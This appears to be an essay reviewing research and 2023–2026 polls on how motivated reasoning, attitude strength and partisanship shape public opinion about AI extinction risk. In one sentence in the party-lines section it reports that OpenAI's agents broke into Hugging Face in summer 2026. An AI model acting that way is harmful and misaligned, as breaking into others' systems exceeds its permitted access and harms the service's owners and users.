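Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, criticise two common experimental designs. In Outcome Switching, researchers describe identical methods as reaching either a politically welcome conclusion or an unwelcome one. In Party Cues, they attribute identical information to either the reader's own side or the other side. When readers judge the two versions differently, researchers conclude that political motives distorted their reasoning. Tappin and colleagues object that changing the conclusion or the source often changes more than the reader's political motive. For example, one conclusion may fit her existing beliefs better than the other, and she may have good reasons to trust one source more.

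The 1979 death penalty experiment used Outcome Switching, so the students' ratings can't show whether they wanted the death penalty to deter murder or merely expected it to. Taber and Lodge's students spent longer on opposing arguments, but they could have done so for either reason. In a 2019 review, James Druckman and Mary McGrath similarly argued that the evidence for motivated reasoning about climate change fits equally well with people who want to be accurate but disagree about which sources are credible.

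In most political disputes, people tend to expect the outcome they want. Supporters of the death penalty, for example, usually want it to work and expect it to. But people who think AI will probably kill everyone presumably don't want it to. If they dismiss reassuring evidence, it can't be because they want to survive, but it might be because they want to have been right.

The wish to survive also can't explain much of the disagreement, because nearly everyone has it. It could make the whole public too optimistic, but motives would polarize an audience only if they pushed believers and sceptics in opposite directions.

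### Doubling a penny

The experiments closest to this question concern how people think about AI's progress. In *Unaware and Unaccepting*, Meikle and Bonner (2024) studied two reasons people might underestimate it. One is exponential growth bias, the tendency to picture repeated doubling as closer to a straight line. The other is a reluctance to accept what rapid growth would lead to.

According to the University of Kansas' *People underestimate AI capabilities due to ‘exponential growth bias,’ study finds*, Meikle recruited several hundred Americans for two experiments about how people and AI systems might live together decades from now. One question asked them to imagine that AI equalled human intelligence twenty years from now and to say how positive they felt about that future. Meikle and Bonner found that exponential growth bias led people to underestimate AI's capabilities, and that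 people rejected the unpleasant implications of rapid progress even when they had predicted the rate of growth themselves.

Meikle argues that most people think AI won't be smarter than humans because they don't want it to be, since "we're motivated to believe things we want to have happen".

The first finding can be explained without wishful thinking. *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases* reviews earlier work that found exponential growth bias on many subjects, even among people with advanced training in mathematics. In an experiment in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, people guessed how many coronavirus cases there had been on each of five days in March 2020. They underestimated the growth by 45.7 percent on average. Their guesses rose in roughly a straight line, too high for the first three days and too low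 for the last two, whereas wishful thinkers should have guessed too low every day.

The university's own article contains a good example of an error that presumably didn't come from wanting a particular answer. Meikle asks whether you would rather have a billion dollars or a penny doubled 64 times, and the article gives the value of the doubled penny as more than 184 billion dollars. The correct figure is about 184 quadrillion dollars, a million times as much.

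The second finding is more interesting, because the participants had accepted the premise. For example, someone might expect AI's abilities to double every two years and match a person's in twenty years, but say that AI will be only slightly ahead twenty years after that. By her own figures, AI's abilities will have doubled ten more times by then, making it about a thousand times as capable as a person.

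She may be refusing to look at an unpleasant conclusion, or she may have failed to work out the ten doublings, which is exponential growth bias again. Or she may think that growth will slow down, or that "a thousand times as capable as a person" doesn't mean much. A person can reasonably treat an absurd-looking conclusion as a sign that something is wrong with the premise, even one she has just supplied herself.

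Researchers could isolate motive by randomly assigning some people to apply the same growth rates to something they would welcome, such as the number of diseases doctors can cure. If people accepted what the figures implied there but not for superhuman AI, wishful thinking would become a much better explanation. The university's account mentions no such comparison. As described there, the experiments are reasonable evidence that people underestimate fast growth, but only suggestive evidence that they do so because they want to. The experiments also concern how capable AI will become, and someone could accept every doubling and still think, as Yann LeCun does, that people will keep it under control.

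### Parking permits, cars and prisoners

Another way to look for motivated reasoning is to ask people a question with a right answer and see whether their attitudes keep them from answering correctly. Hemesath and Tepe (2025), in *Motivated reasoning about artificial intelligence in public policy*, did this in two preregistered experiments in Germany, with 1,692 and 2,464 participants. The experiments covered how well AI performs public tasks, not extinction or any other catastrophe.

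Participants saw a small table of results from an invented evaluation and had to choose which of two approaches performed better. In the parking-permit version, the table compared two ways of handling applications. With the first, 348 applicants were satisfied and 98 were dissatisfied. With the second, 202 were satisfied and 41 were dissatisfied. The first had more satisfied applicants, but the second had a higher satisfaction rate, 83 percent compared with 78 percent.

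Some participants saw neutral labels, "Municipality A" and "Municipality B". Others saw the same numbers with one row labeled as human clerks and the other as AI, and the researchers randomized which row was which. The second experiment used similar tables to compare the safety of self-driving and conventional cars, and how well AI and psychiatric experts predict which prisoners will reoffend. Before seeing any of the tables, participants answered questions about their attitudes to AI and whether the government should regulate it more strictly.

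The table below compares people at the ends of the attitude scale with people who saw neutral labels. An answer is "welcome" if it matches the person's attitude to AI, for example when someone who likes AI sees numbers that favour AI.

| Task | Correct overall | When the right answer was welcome | When it was unwelcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parking permits | 52% | About 20 points more likely to be correct | More than 20 points less likely |
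| Self-driving cars | 66% | Similar to parking permits | Similar to parking permits |
| Predicting reoffending | 61% | No clear difference | A similarly large drop |

With neutral labels, attitudes to AI made no difference, so enthusiasts weren't better or worse at arithmetic. When the labels weren't neutral, views on regulation mattered much less than attitudes to AI. They had a clear effect only on reoffending, where people whose views clashed with the right answer were up to 15 percentage points less likely to choose it. But this comparison is uncertain, because answers to the regulation questions weren't very consistent with one another. Hemesath and Tepe therefore used only one of the questions, and the effects were considerably larger when they tried a different one.

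Motivated reasoning could produce the main result. At first glance, the row with 348 satisfied customers looks better. Someone who likes that answer may stop there, while someone who dislikes it has a reason to look again and notice the 98 complaints. People who liked AI and people who disliked it erred in opposite directions, so a bias like this could polarize an audience.

Prior belief could have the same effect. Suppose 40 out of every 100 people can't make sense of the table and guess. With neutral labels, about 20 of them will be right. If all 40 think that AI generally does a good job and guess accordingly, they will all be right when the numbers favour AI and all be wrong when they don't. The share of correct answers among all 100 people then moves by 20 points in each direction, about as much as Hemesath and Tepe found, without anyone reasoning toward a conclusion they wanted. Guessing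 on this scale is plausible in the parking permit task, where 52 percent of answers were correct, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. Neither account obviously explains why accuracy in the reoffending task fell only when the correct answer was unwelcome.

The attitude questions can't separate the two explanations because they mix feelings with beliefs. Some cover whether AI is exciting or sinister, and others cover whether it improves performance and makes errors. Someone who scores as hostile to AI may simply expect it to do badly, which is a prior belief about what the table measures.

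Hemesath and Tepe acknowledge that participants may have been unsure how reliable the table was and given it less weight when it contradicted them. They suggest attributing the same numbers to an independent scientific body or to a partisan think tank. That would show how much trust matters, but it would share the weakness that Tappin and colleagues find in Party Cues. A better test would ask people beforehand how well they expect AI to perform, then compare people who have the same expectation but differ in how much they want it to succeed.

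Even so, the study is the best available evidence that people's attitudes to AI can affect how they read numbers about it. Attitudes could have far more influence on how people judge arguments about extinction, because listeners can't check the answer in a table.

### What each side suspects of the other

People who worry about AI risk often suspect sceptics of protecting their income. Someone who works for an AI company, or owns part of one, has an obvious motive to believe that its product won't end the world. A researcher may not want to believe that her life's work is dangerous, or may keep quiet for fear of looking foolish in front of colleagues. People with no stake in the industry could also favour the sceptical view, because it is unpleasant to think that your children may not grow up.

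Sceptics, in turn, suggest motives for believing in the danger. Warnings of extinction bring donations to safety organisations, sell books and give the people who make them an important part in history. They also bind a community together, and a member who starts to doubt the danger may risk losing friends and a job. Sceptics also suspect that some people forecast powerful AI soon because they hope to live to see it.

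Some of these charges come from alignment researchers themselves. One of them, who studied cognitive biases before moving into the field, wrote the Alignment Forum post *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias and AI risk theory*. The post argues that bias matters more where direct evidence is scarce, as it is in predictions about AI's effects. It adds that confirmation bias acts at several stages of thinking, so its effects compound.

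A slight bias on each step of an argument could greatly change how likely the conclusion seems. Suppose, as an invented example, that the case for extinction depends on five claims, and a neutral person gives each an 80 percent chance of being true if the earlier ones are. The whole argument then has a 33 percent chance of being right. Someone who leans slightly toward the conclusion and gives each claim 88 percent ends up at 53 percent, while someone who leans the other way and gives each 72 percent ends up at 19 percent. Both differ from the neutral person by only eight points on any single claim, which few people would notice in themselves.

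Some biases don't depend on wanting a particular conclusion. *When AI ethicists shoot from the hip*, a paper on AI ethics rather than extinction, argues that three evolved habits of mind lead people to treat too many developments in AI as pressing moral problems: seeing agency where there is none, moralising about anything that stirs strong feelings, and spreading morally charged information too readily. These habits are more like errors of perception than wishful thinking. The paper describes its own case as "indirect and circumstantial", and a critic could give an equally neat explanation of why people evolved to ignore distant dangers.

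People can find a motive to explain almost any claim. The head of an AI company might say that the risk of extinction is negligible to keep regulators away, or that it is serious to advertise how powerful his product is. Since a profit motive can explain either statement, it alone gives us no reason to expect one rather than the other. Profit motives also don't fully explain which side each speaker took in the Toronto debate. LeCun worked for Meta, but Melanie Mitchell, who was on the same side, worked at a research institute.

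### When a motive matters

Pointing out someone's motive for making an argument doesn't refute it. LeCun's employer doesn't affect whether he is right that people will build superhuman AI step by step. Nate Soares had a book to promote at Harvard, but this has no bearing on whether engineers can make a machine do exactly what they intend. People who want an argument to be wrong may also search hard enough to find a real flaw in it.

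A speaker's motives matter when a listener has to rely on the speaker's word. Suppose an independent expert would call a system safe 90 percent of the time if it were safe and 20 percent of the time if it were dangerous. Her statement that it is safe has a likelihood ratio of 4.5, which raises a listener's confidence that the system is safe from 50 percent to 82 percent. A company's expert might call it safe 90 percent of the time if it were safe and 60 percent of the time if it were dangerous. His statement has a ratio of 1.5, so it should raise the same listener's confidence only to 60 percent. He may be sincere, but his reassurance is less informative because he would probably have given it even if the system were dangerous.

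A motivated speaker can also mislead without saying anything false, by leaving out facts that don't help their case. Hearing both sides partly remedies this, because an opponent has good reason to supply the missing facts, but it doesn't help when listeners don't want to hear them.

### Do interests predict beliefs?

If money or status shaped beliefs about extinction, people with more at stake should be more likely to hold views that suit their interests. Nobody seems to have tested this properly for AI risk. The studies of experts recorded how familiar they were with AI safety or how well they forecast, but not whether they owned shares in AI companies or depended on grants from funders worried about extinction.

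Even a strong correlation between people's jobs and their beliefs about AI risk would be difficult to interpret, because beliefs also affect which jobs people take. Suppose half of 1,000 graduates are worried about extinction, and AI companies hire 30 percent of the unworried ones but only 10 percent of the worried ones. The companies then have 150 unworried recruits and 50 worried ones, so 25 percent of their recruits are worried, compared with 56 percent of the graduates who went elsewhere. This difference could be mistaken for an effect of salaries on beliefs, even though nobody changed their mind. The same problem applies to safety organisations, which attract people who are already worried.

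Researchers could follow people over time and compare those who got jobs at AI companies with similar applicants who narrowly missed out. Better, they could randomly assign people a motive to reach a particular conclusion about AI risk.

*A representative survey experiment of motivated climate change denial* (Stoetzer and Zimmermann, 2024) tested whether people play down human responsibility for global warming to excuse their own behaviour. In one part of the experiment, about 800 Americans could either donate $20 to fighting climate change or keep the money. Another 800 could only decide how to split $20 between two climate charities. Everyone then had to answer a surprise question about how many of 100 climate scientists doubt that human activity is the main cause of global warming, with extra payment for accuracy.

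People who had just taken money at the climate's expense had a reason to think that the science was doubtful. About 41 percent of those who could take the $20 did so. Yet everyone who could take it, as a group, guessed that 33 scientists were doubters, compared with 36 in the other group. Motivated reasoning would have raised the first group's guess, but it was lower, by an amount small enough to be chance. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from 5.3 points lower to 0.8 points higher. If the temptation affected only the people who took the money, even the top of that range would mean that they inflated their guesses by about two points.

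Temptation also made no clear difference to whether people chose to watch a video that played down climate change. About half of each group chose it. Among people who could keep the money, those who did were more likely to choose the video. A likely explanation is that people who care less about the climate tend to do both. Without the comparison group, it would have looked as if people were seeking an excuse for keeping the money.

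This is strong evidence against a financial motive when $20 is at stake. A career is worth much more than that, and paying for accuracy may have discouraged people from fooling themselves. In its summary of the study, IZA sees some indication of another form of motivated reasoning, in which rejecting climate science is part of certain groups' political identity. Offering people $20 wouldn't reveal much about that form.

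Researchers could easily adapt the design to AI. Some participants would choose whether to keep $20 or give it to research on preventing an AI catastrophe, while others would choose only how to divide it between two such projects. Everyone would then guess what share of AI researchers put the risk of extinction above a given level, and would earn a bonus for coming close to the figure in a published survey. A second version could test for bias in the other direction by giving people a reason to exaggerate the risk, such as praise from a group they had just joined.

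## Are opinions about AI extinction too new and weakly held to polarize?

Many people had probably never thought about AI extinction until a pollster or a debate brought it up. Attitude polarization requires people to start on opposite sides, so an audience without existing opinions might instead follow whichever speaker made the better case. Decades of research on surveys support this argument. But in an experiment on nanotechnology, people who had barely heard of the subject seemed to divide over it after reading two paragraphs.

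### Answers without opinions

In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), the political scientist Philip Converse examined interviews in which the same Americans answered the same questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. One question was whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business. Many people changed sides between interviews, yet their 1956 answers predicted their 1960 answers about as well as they predicted their 1958 ones. If people had been gradually changing their minds, the 1956 answers should have predicted the 1960 answers less well. Converse concluded that a small group, probably less than a fifth of the sample, had fixed opinions on this question and that everyone else answered more or less at random.

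Suppose 20 percent of people give the same answer in every interview and the rest pick one at random each time, with both groups' answers having the same average and spread. The correlation between answers in any two interviews is then 0.2, however far apart the interviews are. If everyone's opinion instead drifted, and the correlation over each two-year interval was 0.2, the correlation over four years would be only 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.04.

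A crowd like Converse's, in which few people have settled views, could also make polarization hard to detect. Half of an audience of 1,000 might be classed as believers based on their first answer, though only 100 of those 500 have a settled view. If a debate raised those 100 people's risk estimates by ten points and left the other 400 unchanged, the average among believers would rise by only two points compared with a control group. A study needs about 25 times as many people to detect an effect a fifth as large.

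Christopher Achen, another political scientist, replied in 1975 that vague questions could produce much of this instability even if people had real opinions. Someone who is always mildly worried about AI might put the chance of extinction at 5 percent in March and 15 percent in June because she has no practice expressing worry as a number. If Achen is right, averaging her answers to several questions should reveal a steadier view.

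John Zaller offered an explanation between these two in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). He argued that most people hold conflicting reasons and answer a survey by averaging the ones that happen to come to mind. Suppose someone has heard one reason to fear AI and one reason not to, which puts her at 50 percent on a scale of concern. If she hears another reason to fear it, she moves to two out of three, or 67 percent. Someone who already knows ten reasons on each side moves only to 11 out of 21, or 52 percent. If the first person forgets the new reason by the next week, she returns to 50 percent.

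Zaller argues that people reject an argument that conflicts with their values only if they notice the conflict, and that to notice it they often need to know which politicians or groups are on which side. Well-informed people should therefore divide most when leaders disagree. People hearing about AI extinction for the first time should be more willing to accept points from both speakers.

Some evidence suggests that opinions about AI in general work this way. Second Raven's *What Do People Really Think About AI?* describes a survey of 500 American adults on 30 October 2025, in which 50 percent agreed that AI products and services have more benefits than drawbacks and 20 percent disagreed. An AI interviewer then asked what they had been thinking about. Among those who had considered only the effects on individuals, 62 percent had agreed and 10 percent had disagreed. Among the 36 percent who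 had also considered society, 31 percent had agreed and 39 percent had disagreed.

Second Raven concludes that people's answers depended entirely on what they were thinking about, but the survey can't establish that. People who already disliked AI may have been more likely to think about lost jobs and surveillance, or may have mentioned them afterwards to justify their answers. Asking a randomly chosen group to think about society first would show how much the answers depend on what comes to mind.

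### What makes an attitude strong

Psychologists usually define a strong attitude as one that lasts, resists attack, affects how a person interprets new information and guides behavior, a definition Jon Krosnick and Richard Petty set out in 1995. An attitude can be strong because it is extreme, comes to mind quickly, feels certain or important, or is based on a lot of knowledge or thought.

These features don't always occur together. One person might have read three books on AI risk, think about it every day and still be unsure whether the danger is 5 percent or 50. Another might be completely certain that the danger is nonsense without ever having heard an argument for it. Both attitudes are strong in some respects and weak in others, so asking only how much people know won't show whether they are likely to resist the arguments in a debate.

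### Two paragraphs about nanotechnology

The best evidence that people can divide over an unfamiliar technology comes from an experiment by Dan Kahan of Yale Law School and his colleagues. The experiment tested cultural cognition, the theory that people's beliefs about a risk tend to fit their values. For example, someone who admires business finds it uncomfortable to believe that an industry is dangerous, because that would justify restricting it, while someone who blames business for inequality finds the same belief easy to accept.

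Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2008), in *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions*, surveyed about 1,850 American adults online in December 2006. They measured people's values on two scales, one from hierarchical to egalitarian and the other from individualist to communitarian. Everyone read a short, neutral description of nanotechnology, the manipulation of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules. About 1,500 people then said whether its benefits or its risks were greater. The other 350 or so first read, in random order, a paragraph on benefits, such as stronger materials and new treatments for disease, and one on risks, such as harm from inhaled particles and threats to privacy.

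In the group that read only the description, 53 percent had heard nothing about nanotechnology before, and another 28 percent had heard a little. Even so, 89 percent gave an opinion. The table shows average answers on a four-point scale, with higher numbers meaning a more favourable view.

| Values | Description only | With benefits and risks | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical individualist | 2.65 | 2.81 | +0.16 |
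| Hierarchical communitarian | 2.63 | 2.47 | −0.16 |
| Egalitarian individualist | 2.56 | 2.60 | +0.04 |
| Egalitarian communitarian | 2.73 | 2.57 | −0.16 |
| Everyone | 2.66 | 2.65 | −0.01 |

The overall average hardly changed, which hid opposite effects on two groups. Hierarchical individualists who read the information were more favourable than those who didn't, while egalitarian communitarians who read it were less favourable. The two groups' views didn't differ significantly without the information, but with it they were 0.24 points apart in the direction Kahan and colleagues had predicted.

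Familiarity didn't make people more favourable to nanotechnology either. Reading information about it didn't change the average view of people new to the subject. Polls had found that people who knew about nanotechnology liked it more, and some researchers expected the rest of the public to follow as they learned. In this experiment, too, 81 percent of those familiar with it thought its benefits were greater than its risks, compared with 47 percent of the others. But the familiar group was also less worried about mad cow disease, private gun ownership and pornography, which learning about nanotechnology can hardly explain. Individualists were more likely to have read about nanotechnology in the first place.

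### How much did people really divide?

Kahan (2010), in *Fixing the Communications Failures*, writes that people given balanced information "immediately splintered into highly polarized factions", but the averages are much less dramatic. If only 16 in every 100 people moved one answer along the scale, that would produce a difference of 0.16. Egalitarian communitarians still averaged slightly above 2.5, the middle of the scale. However, the groups included people whose values were only just on one side of the dividing line, so people with strong values may have moved further apart.

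The statistical evidence is also fairly thin. If each of the four groups made up about a quarter of the sample, and answers had a standard deviation of about 0.9, a difference of 0.16 within one group would have a standard error of about 0.11. Neither of the two opposing shifts would be convincing alone, but they are more convincing together, because the gap between hierarchical individualists and egalitarian communitarians changed by 0.32 points, with a standard error of about 0.15. Kahan and colleagues used one-tailed tests, which count only a difference in the predicted direction, so such a difference reaches significance more easily.

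The result only partly fits the theory, which holds that hierarchical people are relatively relaxed about technological risk. Hierarchical communitarians became as wary as egalitarian ones, so how individualist people were seems to have mattered more in this experiment than how hierarchical they were. The review *The Evolving Field of Risk Communication* lists a broader criticism, that the theory doesn't clearly separate culture from values, worldviews and political ideology.

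The groups also didn't start with opposing views of nanotechnology, so this result is closer to what Kuhn and Lao call articulating a position than to attitude polarization. It would still matter at an AI debate if the side newcomers took depended on what sort of people they were.

*Biased Assimilation, Polarization, and Cultural Credibility*, by Kahan, Slovic and colleagues, reports a second experiment, with some 1,600 Americans, that repeated the basic result. People again interpreted arguments about nanotechnology in line with their values, at least when the researchers didn't attribute the arguments to particular experts. *Toward a Comprehensive Strategy for Nanotechnology Risk Communication* (Kahan and Rejeski, 2009) summarises a third experiment, which varied which use of the technology people had in mind. Thinking about consumer goods made individualists see more benefits and egalitarians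 and communitarians see more risks. Thinking about equipment for monitoring pollution had the opposite effect. These are useful checks by the same team, but an independent repeat of the original design would be more persuasive.

Outside the laboratory, the public never split over nanotechnology. Kahan and Rejeski had warned that it seemed about to become as divisive as nuclear power and genetically modified food, although they didn't think this was inevitable. Eight years later, Kahan, Jamieson and colleagues acknowledged in *Culturally Antagonistic Memes and the Zika Virus* (2017) that no sizeable cultural group in the United States was strongly opposed to it. They also pointed out that this lack of conflict is normal. Americans don't fight about medical X-rays or power lines either, and they accepted compulsory hepatitis B vaccination for schoolgirls while many were resisting the vaccine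 for HPV, which is also sexually transmitted and causes cancer.

Differing values can't be enough to divide people over every new risk, because such conflicts would then be far more common. Kahan and colleagues suggest that division also requires inflammatory arguments that one group uses to stigmatise another, so that a person's view of the danger comes to signal which group they belong to. They tested this on the Zika virus, which wasn't divisive at the time. When people read material linking Zika to global warming, those with different values had opposing emotional reactions. When the material linked it to illegal immigration, the reactions were reversed.

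### Which values apply to AI?

People can draw a position on a new technology from their general values only after deciding what kind of issue it is. An individualist who hears about AI extinction for the first time might notice that the proposed remedies restrict private companies and conclude that the danger is exaggerated, or he might imagine a government using AI to control everybody. An egalitarian may distrust the companies' race for profit or the companies' own warnings. A person who values established authority has some reason both to support the firms and to fear a machine that nobody can command.

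Changing the application of nanotechnology from consumer goods to pollution monitoring was enough to reverse which groups saw more risk. The same could easily be true of AI extinction, so an audience might not divide along any consistent line until politicians or campaigners provide one. This is an inference from other technologies.

The effect of values needn't be wishful thinking. Someone who has watched several technological scares come to nothing may reasonably expect the same of the next one, while someone who remembers leaded petrol and asbestos may trust warnings more. Those prior beliefs about warnings apply to AI even if neither person has ever thought about it.

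### How strong are opinions about AI extinction?

One way to measure how strongly people hold opinions about AI extinction is to see whether they mention AI unprompted. Between 31 July and 2 August 2024, Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults to list the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. About 9 percent mentioned AI, compared with 58 percent for climate change, 42 percent for nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction, 37 percent for pandemics and 25 percent for asteroids and other cosmic events. The Existential Risk Observatory, which tries to raise awareness of such dangers, had earlier asked a similar question, and 7 percent of Americans and 11 percent of Dutch people mentioned AI.

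More people choose AI when they see it on a list. In a 2023 YouGov poll that listed possible causes, 17 percent picked it. Rethink Priorities points out that YouGov's respondents seem to have chosen about two items each, while nearly all of its own named three. That difference should have made the YouGov figure lower. Perhaps the idea hadn't occurred to people but seemed plausible once they saw it, or perhaps they had thought of it but worried about looking silly.

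In an earlier American survey by Rethink Priorities, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction before 2100 was about 15 percent, although the most common answer was about 1 percent. Since only about 7 percent of people mention AI when asked for likely causes of extinction, many of those estimates were probably made up on the spot. But people could list only three causes, so some may have left out AI because they thought three others were likelier.

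The 9 percent also leaves out committed sceptics, so it doesn't measure how many people have strong opinions. Someone who has followed the debate for years and is certain that the danger is imaginary would never list AI as a likely cause of extinction. Polarization needs both committed believers and committed sceptics, and the question can identify only the believers. These counts are also at least two years old, and people have heard much more about AI risk since, so a repeat of the survey today would probably find a higher figure.

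At the Harvard event in March 2026, only 17 percent of the fairly well-informed audience arrived very or completely confident in their risk estimates, yet nearly everyone agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority. A debate might therefore change the estimates a lot without changing the agreement about priorities. The general public could differ from this audience in both its confidence and its level of agreement.

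AI Impacts' poll suggests that many risk estimates are noisy even over a few minutes. But a test that short doesn't show whether opinions last for months, and some people may have repeated their first number from memory.

Three interviews with the same people would give a better answer. If r₁₂ is the correlation between the first and second answers, and so on, the share of the variation in answers that reflects real differences between people is

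r₁₂ × r₂₃ ÷ r₁₃.

This assumes that the amount of noise is the same each time. Suppose risk estimates given three months apart had a correlation of 0.6, and those given six months apart had a correlation of 0.5. The formula gives 0.72, so 28 percent of the variation would be noise. Dividing 0.6 by 0.72 then gives a correlation of 0.83 between people's underlying opinions three months apart, so those opinions would be changing slowly, and less than the raw answers suggest. With Converse's pattern, where all three correlations are about 0.2, the formula implies that underlying opinions never change but account for only a fifth of the variation. That result could mean that a few people have fixed opinions or that everybody answers imprecisely, so it doesn't settle Converse's dispute with Achen.

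The evidence on whether people act on their opinions is more indirect. Extinction messages did poorly in Trippenbach and colleagues' test, and people commonly object that other problems matter more. Both findings suggest that the issue has low importance for many people, which makes their opinions on it weaker even when they hold them with confidence. A stricter measure would be whether voters reject a candidate they otherwise like because of the candidate's position on AI.

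People's actions can also be a misleading guide to how strongly they hold an opinion. Kahan and colleagues observe that one person's vote or purchase hardly affects a danger facing all of society, while the opinions that person expresses can matter a great deal to friends and colleagues. If AI risk became a test of loyalty in some groups, their members might defend a position fiercely in conversation but never write to a politician about it.

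### What each kind of opinion would do

The theories predict different reactions to a debate, and the differences are clearest if researchers question people again some weeks later.

| Opinions beforehand | Just after the debate | Weeks later | Who would move apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak, with no link to people's values | A large shift toward the stronger case | Mostly gone | Nobody |
| Weak, but linked to people's values | Little change on average | Gone, unless their group keeps repeating the arguments | People with different values |
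| Strong | A small shift | Any change tends to last | Believers and sceptics, if anyone |

The Harvard newcomers, whose opinions shifted much more than the experts' did, seem to fit the first row. Hoes and Gilardi's headlines had only a small effect, but people who take in little of a message won't change their opinions much, even if they hold them weakly.

Velez and Liu's participants, in the last row, held very strong opinions, and civil arguments on both sides still didn't make them more extreme. This is evidence that weak opinions aren't the only thing preventing polarization over AI. If opinions about AI extinction grow stronger over time, small shifts are therefore more likely than divergence, at least while the arguments stay civil.

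To tell the first two rows apart, researchers would have to measure people's values before the debate as well as their risk estimates. Otherwise, if individualists became less worried and communitarians more worried, the results could look the same as if nobody had been listening. The follow-up interview is just as important. If the Harvard newcomers had returned to their old estimates by April, that would be strong evidence that they had been reporting whatever was on their minds that evening.

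## Are opinions about AI extinction dividing along party lines?

American liberals and conservatives were about equally likely to worry in 2023 that AI would end humanity, but concern has since risen sharply among liberals while barely changing among conservatives. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42 percent of liberals and 45 percent of conservatives were concerned in 2023. By September 2026, the shares were 61 percent of liberals and 44 percent of conservatives.

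YouGov's standard question is how concerned people are about the possibility that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth", and YouGov normally counts those who answer "very" or "somewhat". The figure for liberals rose by 19 points, which is unlikely to be due to chance. Even if each survey had included only 300 liberals, sampling error would rarely have shifted the figure by more than about ten points.

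The public as a whole showed no such rise, at least until the spring of 2026. YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023) reports that 46 percent of 20,810 adults were concerned on 3 April 2023. That November, YouGov found that 43 percent of 1,989 adults were. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports 36 percent in a late 2024 survey of 1,110 adults. The share was back up to 45 percent when YouGov (2026) surveyed 1,099 adult citizens from 31 March to 2 April.

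If liberals make up about 30 percent of adults, a 19-point rise among them would lift the national figure by nearly six points unless other people became less worried. The national figure in the spring was no higher than in April 2023, so much of the rise among liberals may have come in the summer after the spring survey, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. This is uncertain because the spring survey had a margin of error of 3.8 points.

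The gap between Democrats and Republicans is probably narrower than the 17 points between liberals and conservatives, because both parties include moderates.

### The same fear, up to a point

Another September poll seems at first to show that the left and right agree. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) describes a survey of 2,064 American adults that Public First, a London research firm, ran for Politico from 13 to 15 September. Respondents are grouped as right or left by their vote in the 2024 presidential election.

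| | Right | Left | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will almost certainly destroy humanity | 17% | 17% | 0 |
| Significant risk | 17% | 26% | 9 |
| Moderate risk | 27% | 29% | 2 |
| At least a moderate risk (sum of the above) | 61% | 72% | 11 |
| Pause AI development | 44% | 58% | 14 |
| Continue development | 40% | 28% | −12 |

The Blaze emphasises how close the two sides are, and equal shares of each chose the most extreme answer. But the share who see at least a moderate risk is 11 points higher on the left, which is not much smaller than the 14-point gap over a pause.

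Differences in belief still don't seem to explain the whole 14-point gap in support for a pause. If people who saw the same level of risk were equally likely to want a pause, however they voted, the gap would be only 11 points even if everyone who saw at least a moderate risk wanted one and nobody else did. More realistically, seeing at least a moderate risk might make someone 50 points likelier to want a pause, in which case beliefs would account for five or six of the 14 points. This estimate is rough, because with perhaps 700 voters on each side, each gap has a margin of error of at least five points. But some voters on the left and right who see the same danger probably want different things done about it.

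### Agreeing about the danger but not the remedy

Two voters might both think there is a 10 percent chance that AI will destroy humanity if American companies carry on as they are. One thinks a pause would give researchers time to make AI safer and cut the risk to 5 percent. The other thinks a pause would let less careful Chinese companies take the lead, raising the risk to 12 percent. Both want to reduce the risk, but only the first has a reason to support a pause. They might also agree about what a pause would do but disagree about how much prosperity they would give up for it.

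A poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre, fits this explanation. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, about eight in ten adults, including most Democrats and most Republicans, say it is extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Republicans are more likely than Democrats to rate economic growth and competition with China as highly important, while Democrats are more likely to rate limiting environmental harm that way. About three-quarters of Democrats think AI is developing too fast, compared with about half of Republicans. Whether someone thinks so depends partly on how dangerous they think AI is and partly on what they want from it.

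The partisan divide over the pace of AI development appears fairly recent. In an April 2023 poll of 2,444 adults, Rethink Priorities (2023) found that support for pausing some AI research didn't vary with political identity, although support for regulating AI did. By late 2025, Fox News was reporting that majorities in every group favored caution, with larger majorities among Democrats and liberals than among Republicans and conservatives.

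The apparent gap between the parties also depends on the answers a poll offers. Politico's results divide people into those who would pause development, those who would continue and those who don't know. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (30 September 2026) gave people four options. Thirty percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47 percent wanted them to slow down. Someone who wants a slowdown has no obvious answer to Politico's question. If Democrats who want a slowdown tend to choose "pause" and Republicans who want one tend to choose "continue", Politico's poll will show a wide gap between people who want much the same thing.

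Quinnipiac also found that 73 percent of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. That is far above YouGov's 45 percent in the spring, but Quinnipiac asked about a possible threat to survival, a much weaker claim than the end of the human race, and polled after a summer of alarming news. A national total of 73 percent is also consistent with almost any gap between the parties.

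Larger majorities leave less room for a partisan divide. In a Quinnipiac poll, 91 percent said it was important for the United States to establish guardrails for AI. Suppose Republicans are about 30 percent of adults. Even if the other 9 percent were all Republicans, about 70 percent of Republicans would still have agreed. Only 9 percent opposed requiring companies to meet independent safety standards if that meant slower development, so at most about three in ten Republicans were opposed. The parties may differ over how much to slow AI development, but there is broad agreement that the industry shouldn't set all its own rules.

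### Why some researchers find no divide

In *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) conclude that AI is "not a polarized issue". They surveyed 2,519 adults for the University of Wisconsin–Madison and found that 48.7 percent of Democrats and 47 percent of Republicans thought AI would be very or extremely risky for society. Views differed much more by age, with 57.4 percent of people aged 18 to 25 holding this view, compared with 44.1 percent of those aged 65 and over.

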